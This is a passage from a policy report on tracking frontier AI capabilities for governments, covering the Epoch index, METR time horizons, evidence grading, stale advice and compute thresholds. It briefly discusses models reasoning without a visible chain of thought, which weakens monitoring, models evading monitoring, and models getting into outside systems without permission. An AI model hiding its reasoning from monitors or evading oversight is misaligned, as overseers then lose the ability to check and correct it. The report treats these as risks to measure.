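The EU's code requires more detail, but most of it isn't made public. Companies that sign the code must give the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, normally by the time they put the model on the market. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can check whether the company's interpretation of the results is reasonable. Companies must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but signing gives a company a straightforward way to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act.

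An ideal system would give the public a report on launch day, as in California, and give regulators the raw samples, as in Europe. Companies could reasonably object to writing a separate document for each government, so regulators should accept the same core report wherever they can.

### Cards for policymakers

None of these rules requires a version that a busy minister could read. A 2024 proposal called for model cards written for policymakers. These cards could use the same headings for every model, covering what has changed, who faces a new risk, which safeguards exist, who tested them and what remains unknown. Officials could then compare several companies' models in a few minutes.

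A developer could also spin a short card more easily, because it could fill one page with the most flattering details, whereas in 300 pages it has to report many awkward ones. A government testing team would be a better author, as long as the developer could correct factual mistakes and the team published any remaining disputes. Britain's AI Security Institute already has the staff to do this for the models it tests. A country without such a team could ask a few independent experts to write the page from the public card, citing a page number for each claim so that officials could check it.

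## Checking company claims against independent tests and technical discussion

An adviser who writes a one-page brief from a public system card is relying on the developer's own tests. Outside groups test many of the same models, and researchers argue in public about what the results mean. These outsiders usually see less than the developer does, but most have no model to sell, and some publish within days.

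### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Models saturate benchmarks so quickly that a single test can rarely compare this year's models with those of three years ago. The research group Epoch AI gets round this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The calculation has four steps:

1. Epoch collects each model's scores from its own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. A model needs at least four scores.
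2. It works out how hard each benchmark is by comparing models that took several of the same ones. If models that do well elsewhere do badly on a benchmark, that benchmark is hard.
3. It gives each model the capability value that best fits all its scores, so a good result on a hard benchmark counts for more.
4. It stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

A computer does the second and third steps together by fitting an S-shaped curve to each benchmark:

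expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply benchmark scores rise as models improve. When *C* equals *D*, the model should score 50%. The scale has no maximum, and a score on it is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

The main source of error is that developers can tune a model to particular benchmarks, which raises its score above its real ability. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, those models are further behind the leaders than the index suggests, which matters to a government estimating how soon anyone will be able to download a model with dangerous abilities.

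Developers may also report only their flattering results, which is partly why Epoch runs its own tests. Google DeepMind paid for the paper behind the method, and some of its staff helped write it. However, Epoch owns the index and publishes the code.

### What a score of 174 means

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. Epoch had calculated in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the gain equals about four months of progress at that rate.

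Fable 5.2 came out 67 days after OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, so the record rose about twice as fast as the trend. But records rise in jumps, and one jump isn't enough to show that the trend has changed.

The baseline score can also change. In September, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra at 166. Epoch recalculates the whole index when it adds models and results, which probably explains the later 169. An adviser who subtracted the September figure from the November one would get a gain of eight points, or about seven months of progress. Both scores in a comparison should come from the same version of the index.

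A policymaker can conclude that the best public model now does better across a wide range of tests than September's best, and that advice based on the September model needs checking. The score is poor evidence of a lasting lead for Anthropic, because GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it about a week later.

The score also doesn't show which abilities improved. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. OpenAI had called Astra "state-of-the-art" in software engineering at launch. Both could be right, since OpenAI and Epoch used different tests, but a minister who had read only the launch announcement would have thought the matter more settled than it was.

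A high score also does not measure how useful a model is at work or how dangerous it is. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The "four months" figure faces a deeper objection. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units, whereas one degree Celsius is always the same step in temperature. Epoch designed its scale so that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but accepts that the things people care about may not rise in step with the scale. Lewis's argument leaves the ranking of models mostly intact, but the conversion into months is rougher, and an adviser should present it as a rule of thumb.

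### METR's time horizons

METR, the non-profit tester, asks how long a task an AI agent can complete, measured by how long the same task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR assembles tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark.
2. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock, and METR averages the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
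3. The model attempts each task several times, and reviewers look for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The curve has a simple formula, in which t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and b is how steeply success falls:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

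If a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and b is 1, it has an 80% chance of success on a three-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 20% on a 48-hour task. METR also publishes the 80% horizon, three hours in this example, which is the better figure for anyone who wants to depend on the model. The gap between the two horizons can be much wider in practice. In March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours for 50% success but only a little over one hour for 80%.

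A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish much faster. METR's human testers are closer to new freelancers than to employees who know the project, and the tasks are tidier than most real work.

METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year.

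The results on judgement were much weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on problems with a checkable answer, but this is harder to do for choosing a research direction.

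The largest source of error is the choice of tasks. In its March analysis, METR (2026) estimated that this alone could often make a time horizon estimate too high or too low by a factor of two. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over seven. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for the same model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

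The tests were weakest on long tasks. Only five of the 31 longest tasks in the 228-task set that METR introduced in January had measured human times (METR, 2026). By May, METR was warning that it couldn't measure reliably above 16 hours. The longer tasks in the November update should help, but people need weeks to attempt them, so good human times will remain scarce.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A steady doubling time doesn't necessarily mean steady progress, because some stretches of the scale are easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*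 (Fithian, 2026) found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

People also extend the horizons well beyond what METR measured. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of five points roughly matched one doubling of METR's horizon, so forecasters have used index scores to estimate horizons for newer models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such estimates with data OpenAI and Google released about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work includes vague or impossible tasks, which make the models look worse, but that could hardly explain the whole gap. Although METR's chart is good evidence of how fast models are improving at checkable technical tasks, it is a poor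 guide to how many jobs they could do.

METR also depends on developers for access. It says the large AI companies have given it free access to their models. The estimate that AI was roughly doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose this, and did, so readers know that they can't check the estimate properly.

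### Artificial Analysis and the government institutes

Artificial Analysis, a commercial testing firm, tests models roughly as customers use them. Its Intelligence Index combines ten tests of economically useful tasks. When the firm tested Fable 5, the model's safeguards diverted about 8% of those tasks to the older Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, so the score partly reflects Opus 4.8's performance. The score is still useful to buyers, who will get the same mixture of models, but it may understate what Fable 5 could do if somebody got past the safeguards. Evaluators like Artificial Analysis couldn't test Mythos 5 because Anthropic hadn't released it to the public.

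The firm also runs a test called AA-Omniscience, which shows how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly, a fault that a general index can hide. Artificial Analysis's figures show that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of such questions in November 2026, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon did so on 4% in October. An official choosing a model to answer questions about benefit rules should give this difference more weight than a few points on an index.

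Government institutes can run tests that would be difficult or illegal for a private firm. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute covers safeguards as well as abilities. In one comparison, experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way past one model's biological safeguards, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Neither Epoch's index nor METR's horizons would have shown that improvement, but outsiders can't repeat this kind of test.

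### Preprints, forums and newsletters

Much of the argument about these numbers takes place in preprints (papers researchers post before peer review) and on sites such as LessWrong, a public forum where professionals and amateurs discuss AI. Newsletters then collect the arguments. Zvi Mowshowitz's, one of the most thorough, often covers a system card or major report within days.

These sources can be months ahead of official ones. On 7 April 2026, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used other test scores to estimate a time horizon of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR added the model to its chart a month later and warned that its measurements were unreliable above 16 hours.

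Forum posts can also draw attention to abilities that the main indexes don't cover. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test of how long a task the model can complete without writing out its reasoning. The limit was probably 15 to 40 minutes, in line with the AI Security Institute's figure of 30 minutes for mathematics. Earlier results from the same test had led to a forecast that models would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. When a model can do more reasoning without writing it down, monitoring its written reasoning reveals less, so a regulator who relies on such monitoring would want to hear about this early.

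Commentators sometimes hold a company to its own rules. Before its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress, defined as roughly double the earlier pace. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared that policy with METR's assessment and concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold. METR's estimates ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, so Anthropic could be above or below it. Still, the day after the assessment appeared, Cotra gave officials a precise question to ask the company.

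Technical discussion is biased in fairly predictable ways. For example, people post when a model amazes or appals them and seldom when it performs about as they expected. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Boris Cherny, the Anthropic employee who created the company's coding tool, calling Fable 5 the biggest improvement he had felt since Opus 4.5. Cherny knows the product extremely well, but he also has an interest in its success because he helps make it.

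Independent test results can also be hyped. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says people have "posted and reposted to death" screenshots of METR's chart. Optimists use the chart to argue that human-level AI is near and pessimists use it to argue that catastrophe is near, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), although it measures neither.

Shared assumptions are harder to spot. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes several analysts who expect very rapid progress, but many of them know one another's work, and they were mostly interpreting the same redacted report or Anthropic's own data. An adviser who treated their views as independent evidence would be far too confident. Mowshowitz says he already believed that AI improving itself this quickly would probably kill everyone, and that the report changed his views only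 slightly.

Anonymity matters less when other people can rerun the work. ErnestScribbler is a pseudonym, but the author published the code and disclosed that AI had written nearly all of it, so a statistician can rerun the analysis without knowing who did it. An anonymous post about a secret model inside a laboratory is harder to check because it gives readers nothing to rerun.

### Grading a claim

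Before passing a claim to a decision-maker, an adviser can take these steps:

1. Rewrite the claim so that it could turn out to be false, with a named model, task, number and date. If it contains two claims, separate them.
2. Trace it to whoever first measured it. Twenty posts about one test are still one test.
3. Write down what that person or company could see and what they stood to gain.
4. Look for an outsider who has repeated the measurement, or for data, code or a proof that anyone can check.
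5. Find the best informed objection and read the reply, if there is one.
6. Give the claim a grade, a date and a note of what evidence would change the grade.

| Grade | Evidence | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Outsiders have repeated the result, or a computer has checked the proof | State it as a fact |
| B | Outsiders have examined good evidence and broadly agree, but can't repeat the whole test | Use it, with a range or a caveat |
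| C | Only the company, or a single tester, has measured it | Name the source, and take only cheap precautions |
| D | Nobody can trace it or check it | Leave it out of the brief, and ask a testing team if it would matter |

The grade rates only the evidence for a claim, so a claim with a low grade can still be urgent if enough is at stake. If a company warns that its model can break into hospital networks, a minister should telephone the hospitals even at grade C, because a call takes little effort, but would need a better grade to ban the model.

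### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described the model as a leap forward in hacking. Holding a model back costs a company sales, which makes the warning more believable, but it also makes the company look powerful and responsible. The claim deserved a grade of C on the day of the announcement.

Within a week, the AI Security Institute's findings gave advisers evidence beyond the company's own claims. METR's chart was less useful because the model scored too close to the top of the chart's scale for METR to say how large the improvement was.

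In June, Epoch reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, meaning to turn them into working attacks, and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding flaws. Anthropic's claim therefore becomes two under step 1, with a B for exploiting flaws and a C for finding them. The claim about exploiting flaws doesn't get an A because restricted access to the model kept most outsiders from repeating the tests.

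The two abilities call for different policies. If models mainly get better at exploitation, attackers can use a newly announced flaw sooner, and the priority is to make hospitals and power companies install fixes within days. If models also find many more unknown flaws, the people who maintain software will need help handling the reports. A minister who heard only about "a leap in hacking" in April couldn't have known which policy to fund first. Telling operators to install fixes faster would have been right in either case and would have cost little.

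### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*.

Three out of 722 is about 0.4%, but this isn't an error rate, because a difficult proof can take a specialist weeks to read. The first day's withdrawals reflect only the mistakes that people could find quickly. They do show how fast outside readers can find a mistake such as a sign error when a company publishes the whole argument instead of only a press release.

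Mowshowitz's newsletter post *New Math from OpenAI* reported that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. That is extraordinary for open research problems, but a busy official who saw only the headline number might have drawn the different conclusion that AI can now solve open problems.

About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. Lean is a programming language for mathematics whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. A proof that passes is correct, whoever or whatever wrote it, so OpenAI's interest in the result no longer matters. A mathematician still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one people care about, and judge whether it is new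 or important. That takes much less time than checking the proof by hand.

On 7 October an adviser could have given an A to each result whose proof had passed the checker and whose statement a specialist had confirmed. The remaining papers would have started at C and moved up one by one as mathematicians read them. The total of 372 also deserved a C, because OpenAI had produced the count and had mixed complete solutions with partial progress.

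## How often advice must be renewed to stay current

An adviser who grades a claim also has to date it, because a new model can make an accurate brief wrong within a week. A government can roughly estimate how far its advice will lag behind current models from how often the advice appears and how long before publication its writers stop taking in evidence.

### A measure of staleness

Suppose a report appears every T months and its evidence stops L months before publication. On publication day, the newest evidence in it is L months old. Just before the next edition, that evidence is L + T months old. Its age rises steadily in between, so a reader who opens the latest edition on a random day is, on average, using evidence of this age:

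average age = L + T/2

| | T | L | Average age | Greatest age | Average lag in index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly report | 12 months | 2 months | 8 months | 14 months | About 9 |
| Quarterly report | 3 months | 1 month | 2.5 months | 4 months | About 3 |
| Monthly brief | 1 month | 0.5 months | 1 month | 1.5 months | About 1 |

The last column assumes that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index keeps rising at its recent rate of 14 points a year. Nine points is almost twice the margin by which Fable 5.2 broke the previous record. One point is less than the three-point difference between Epoch's September and November scores for GPT-6 Astra. By this measure, a government gains a lot from moving from yearly to monthly advice and very little from updating it more often than that.

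The conversion into points is only a rule of thumb because, as Lewis argues, no index of AI ability has equal units. The rate of progress can also change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. If the rate rose by another 90%, a yearly report would be about 18 points behind on average instead of nine.

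The formula also shows whether to publish more often or shorten the review. If a yearly report eliminated its two months of editing and review, its evidence would still average six months old, so it needs to appear more often. A monthly brief that spent two months in review would gain more from a shorter review, because its evidence would average 2.5 months old and publishing it weekly would hardly help.

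Even spacing matters too. The two Key Updates to the *International AI Safety Report* split the time between its first two full editions into gaps of roughly 8.5, 1.5 and 2 months. A random reader is most likely to arrive during the longest gap, so T/2 becomes the sum of the squared gaps divided by twice their total:

(8.5² + 1.5² + 2²) / (2 × 12) ≈ 3.3 months

Three equal gaps of four months would have given two months, with no extra writing. Both figures leave out L, and they overstate the benefit of the updates because each update covered only part of the full report's subject.

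### The models that arrived during the 120 days

A task force that reports once has no next edition, so its evidence keeps getting older until somebody replaces it. The clock for President Trump's Super Intelligence Force started on 15 October 2026, and at least these frontier models came out in the next five weeks:

| Date | Day | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October | 13 | Gemini 4 Carbon, for selected users | Google |
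| 9 November | 25 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic |
| 17 November | 33 | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI |
| 18 November | 34 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon entered the testing firm Artificial Analysis' ranking in first place (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Three weeks later it was fourth, behind new models from Anthropic and OpenAI and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon, which cost about 17% less per task. Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

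If the Force's writers stopped taking in evidence a month before their February deadline, and Congress passed a law based on the report a year after it appeared, the law would rest on evidence that was 13 months old, or about 15 index points behind.

Public releases also lag behind the models companies have internally. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that charts Anthropic published in December include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's own measure of capability. A government that follows only public launches should therefore add some months to L, though it can't know how many without access to the companies.

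### How a threshold in law goes out of date

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made developers report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California and New York later used the same threshold in their laws. No known model had crossed it in 2023, so officials wrote the rule for the next generation of models.

Many models of that generation turned out to need less computing power. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Developers had learned to get more ability out of the same computing power. One of Kaplan's colleagues added that people often overestimate how much computing power Anthropic uses, so a regulator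 who relied on public estimates could have wrongly placed some models above the threshold.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worried that the news would undermine proposed treaties that rely on monitoring large computing centres. A commenter replied that Anthropic's statement, which said only "most", was consistent with Fable and Mythos having used more than 10²⁶ operations. The commenter supposed that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and guessed that newer training methods are about three times as efficient. In that case, a developer could now match Fable 5 with 10²⁶. These are an outsider's guesses, but they show how an equally capable model can fall below a legal threshold when training becomes more efficient.

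California's SB 53 requires a report with each new frontier model. A Claude model below the law's training-compute threshold is exempt, however well it performs. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but the law was supposed to make such reports compulsory.

Governments update these thresholds in different ways. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and send recommendations to the legislature, the first by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change the threshold. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵, and lets the European Commission amend it through a delegated act, a rule the Commission makes under powers the main law gives it. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold without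 changing the general rule.

Europe's lower threshold mostly just takes longer to become outdated. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁵ in about two years.

Replacing computing power with another fixed number might not help much either. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but noted that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost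 the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index, so a limit on loss would not have distinguished between them. Such a limit could also push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

The trend in loss has also changed abruptly. Radar Digital reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, without a matching jump in capabilities. At the new rate, loss would reach in five to 12 months a limit that would have taken four years on the old trend. Anthropic proposes jointly judging what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models AI does itself. This combined assessment should stay relevant for longer than one number, but somebody has to keep running the tests.

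### Kupor's argument against fixed legislation

Scott Kupor, one of the Force's leaders, thinks rigid legislation risks becoming obsolete immediately. He told Curi that the worst mistake would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and build rules on it that have unintended consequences. The 10²⁶ threshold supports his view. Legislators chose a reasonable number, but within about three years it no longer identified the models they were worried about.

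But many legal duties don't depend on what models can do. A duty to report a serious incident within 15 days makes as much sense for the models of 2028 as for those of 2026, and so does protection for whistleblowers. American law has required listed companies to publish regular financial reports since 1934. Companies and accounting have changed since then, but Congress didn't have to rewrite the duty each time because it let the Securities and Exchange Commission decide what the reports must contain.

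Kupor's argument is therefore a good reason to keep technical numbers out of statutes, but it only weakly supports having no statute. It also applies to the voluntary measures he prefers, because an outside auditor who checks a model against last year's list of dangers has the same problem as a regulator enforcing last year's law.

A duty to disclose stays current for a long time, but the definition of who must disclose can quickly become outdated, as SB 53 shows. Revenue is a steadier test than computing power because a company can't fall below a revenue threshold by improving its training methods, but it would miss a small start-up with a dangerous model. A law could cover any developer that meets either test and let an agency update the computing-power test.

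### Ways to keep advice and rules current

| Remedy | What it handles well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly monitoring | Steady progress | A sudden change just after the cut-off |
| Review triggered by an event | Accidents and sudden jumps | Many small changes that add up |
| Expiry date | Rules that nobody would otherwise revisit | Changes before the date |
| Delegated update | An outdated number in a sound law | Faults in the law itself |
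| Emergency panel | A crisis that needs many kinds of expert | Problems that nobody has yet called a crisis |

In aviation, a single event can trigger a review. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and the next day American regulators grounded 171 similar planes until inspectors had checked them. This trigger worked because the failure was obvious. An AI model that gets slightly better at hacking every month produces no such obvious event, so an AI review should also be triggered when the total change since the last review is large enough.

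An expiry date forces legislators to decide whether to renew a rule, though they often decide hastily. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 gave ministers emergency powers for two years, and the House of Commons could vote to end them every six months. In September 2020 members renewed the temporary powers by 330 votes to 24 after a short debate, and they could only accept or reject them as a whole. A rule can also lapse by accident. An American law that protected companies from lawsuits when they shared information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress took six weeks to revive it. An expiry date suits a technical threshold better than a basic duty, since the public loses less if a threshold lapses. Keeping the old threshold in force until an agency publishes a new one would be safer still.

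The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advises the British government during crises but has no power to make decisions. The chief scientific adviser chairs it and chooses experts to suit the emergency. SAGE met more than 100 times about Covid-19 between January 2020 and February 2022, or about once a week, and drew on separate groups of specialists in modelling, behaviour and respiratory viruses.

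Frequent meetings didn't guarantee current evidence. On 16 March 2020 SAGE thought that British cases might be doubling every five to six days. A week later it estimated that the number of intensive care patients was doubling every three to four days. SAGE was meeting often enough, but Britain was testing too few people to show how fast the virus was spreading. In the formula, T was already very short and the problem was L. If cases double every three and a half days, week-old figures show only a quarter of the current number.

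Ministers didn't always act quickly on prompt advice either. On 21 September 2020, SAGE advised them to consider introducing a short lockdown immediately. They chose milder measures, and England's second national lockdown began on 5 November, more than six weeks later. The minutes of the September meeting were published on 12 October, so the public could see the advice.

Britain could convene a panel like SAGE, its Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, after a serious AI incident, with security engineers and hospital managers alongside people who test models. But SAGE could eventually use daily figures from hospitals and laboratories, and no equivalent data exist for AI. The panel would need a testing team and an incident-reporting system already in place, or it would spend its first weeks asking companies for basic facts.

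### Institutions and the pace of change

A government might not need to follow models as closely if their effects arrive slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that how fast AI transforms society is limited more by the speed of human and organisational change than by progress in capabilities. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They also ask whether regulators could make trials faster without reducing safety.

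If they are right, a health minister would learn less from monthly test scores than from a yearly report on how many hospitals use AI, what they use it for, and what went wrong. The same would apply to schools and most jobs, where a nine-point lag on a capability index may matter less than missing data about how people use the models.

Kapoor and colleagues plan to test newer AI models regularly on open-ended research. They think AI has improved much faster on tasks with a checkable answer than on open-ended ones, and they want early warning if that changes. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents had produced.

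Their argument works less well for misuse, because a criminal attacking a hospital can use a new model without waiting for procurement approval. Slow institutions can also be a reason to track capabilities more closely. A hospital that needs six months to replace vulnerable software needs an earlier warning about new hacking capabilities than one that can do it in a week. Monthly reviews make sense for hacking, biological misuse and loss of control, and reviews once or twice a year make sense for jobs and education.

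### A monthly routine

A team of six could do this work: a head who can reach the minister directly, two practitioners on short contracts, a statistician, a lawyer who knows which rules contain technical numbers, and an editor. Paying all six the top salary that Britain's AI Security Institute gives staff below its senior leaders would cost £870,000 a year, about 1.3% of the institute's budget.

1. *Days 1 to 15.* The team collects new system cards, independent test results, incident reports and findings from the government's own testers. It stops taking in evidence on day 15.
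2. *Days 16 to 22.* The practitioners and the statistician grade the main claims. The lawyer checks whether any of them makes existing advice or a legal threshold out of date.
3. *Days 23 to 27.* About a dozen outside experts comment in writing and declare their interests.
4. *Last day of the month.* The team sends ministers one page on what has changed, which advice no longer holds and what to do about it. In some months the right answer will be "nothing".

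The companies could also supply useful data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. These figures give some information about unreleased models, which public test scores can't. Anthropic produces the figures itself for now, but it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access like that of its internal risk teams. A government could ask every leading developer for the same numbers on the same day each month.

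The team would also keep a public register of the government's current advice on AI. Each entry would give the date of its supporting evidence, the event that should trigger a review, and the date the advice expires if nobody renews it. Officials who find an old report could then see whether to rely on it. The register would also stop the team from spending every month on whichever model was getting the most attention.

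This schedule gives T = 1 and L = 0.5, so the evidence would be a month old on average. But in November 2026 the evidence would have included Fable 5.2, released on the 9th, and missed GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the 17th. Ministers would not have read about Astra's High rating for AI self-improvement until the end of December.

The team therefore needs a way to send an alert between briefs. It could do so within three days whenever one of these things happens:

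- a developer puts a public model in a higher risk category than any of its earlier ones
- the best score on a main index has risen by five points since the last brief
- a model gets into outside systems without permission
- anyone can download a model with an ability that developers had previously restricted

OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra would have triggered the first of these, and ministers would have had a short note by 20 November. The team could then have used the December brief to correct any mistakes it had made in the rush.
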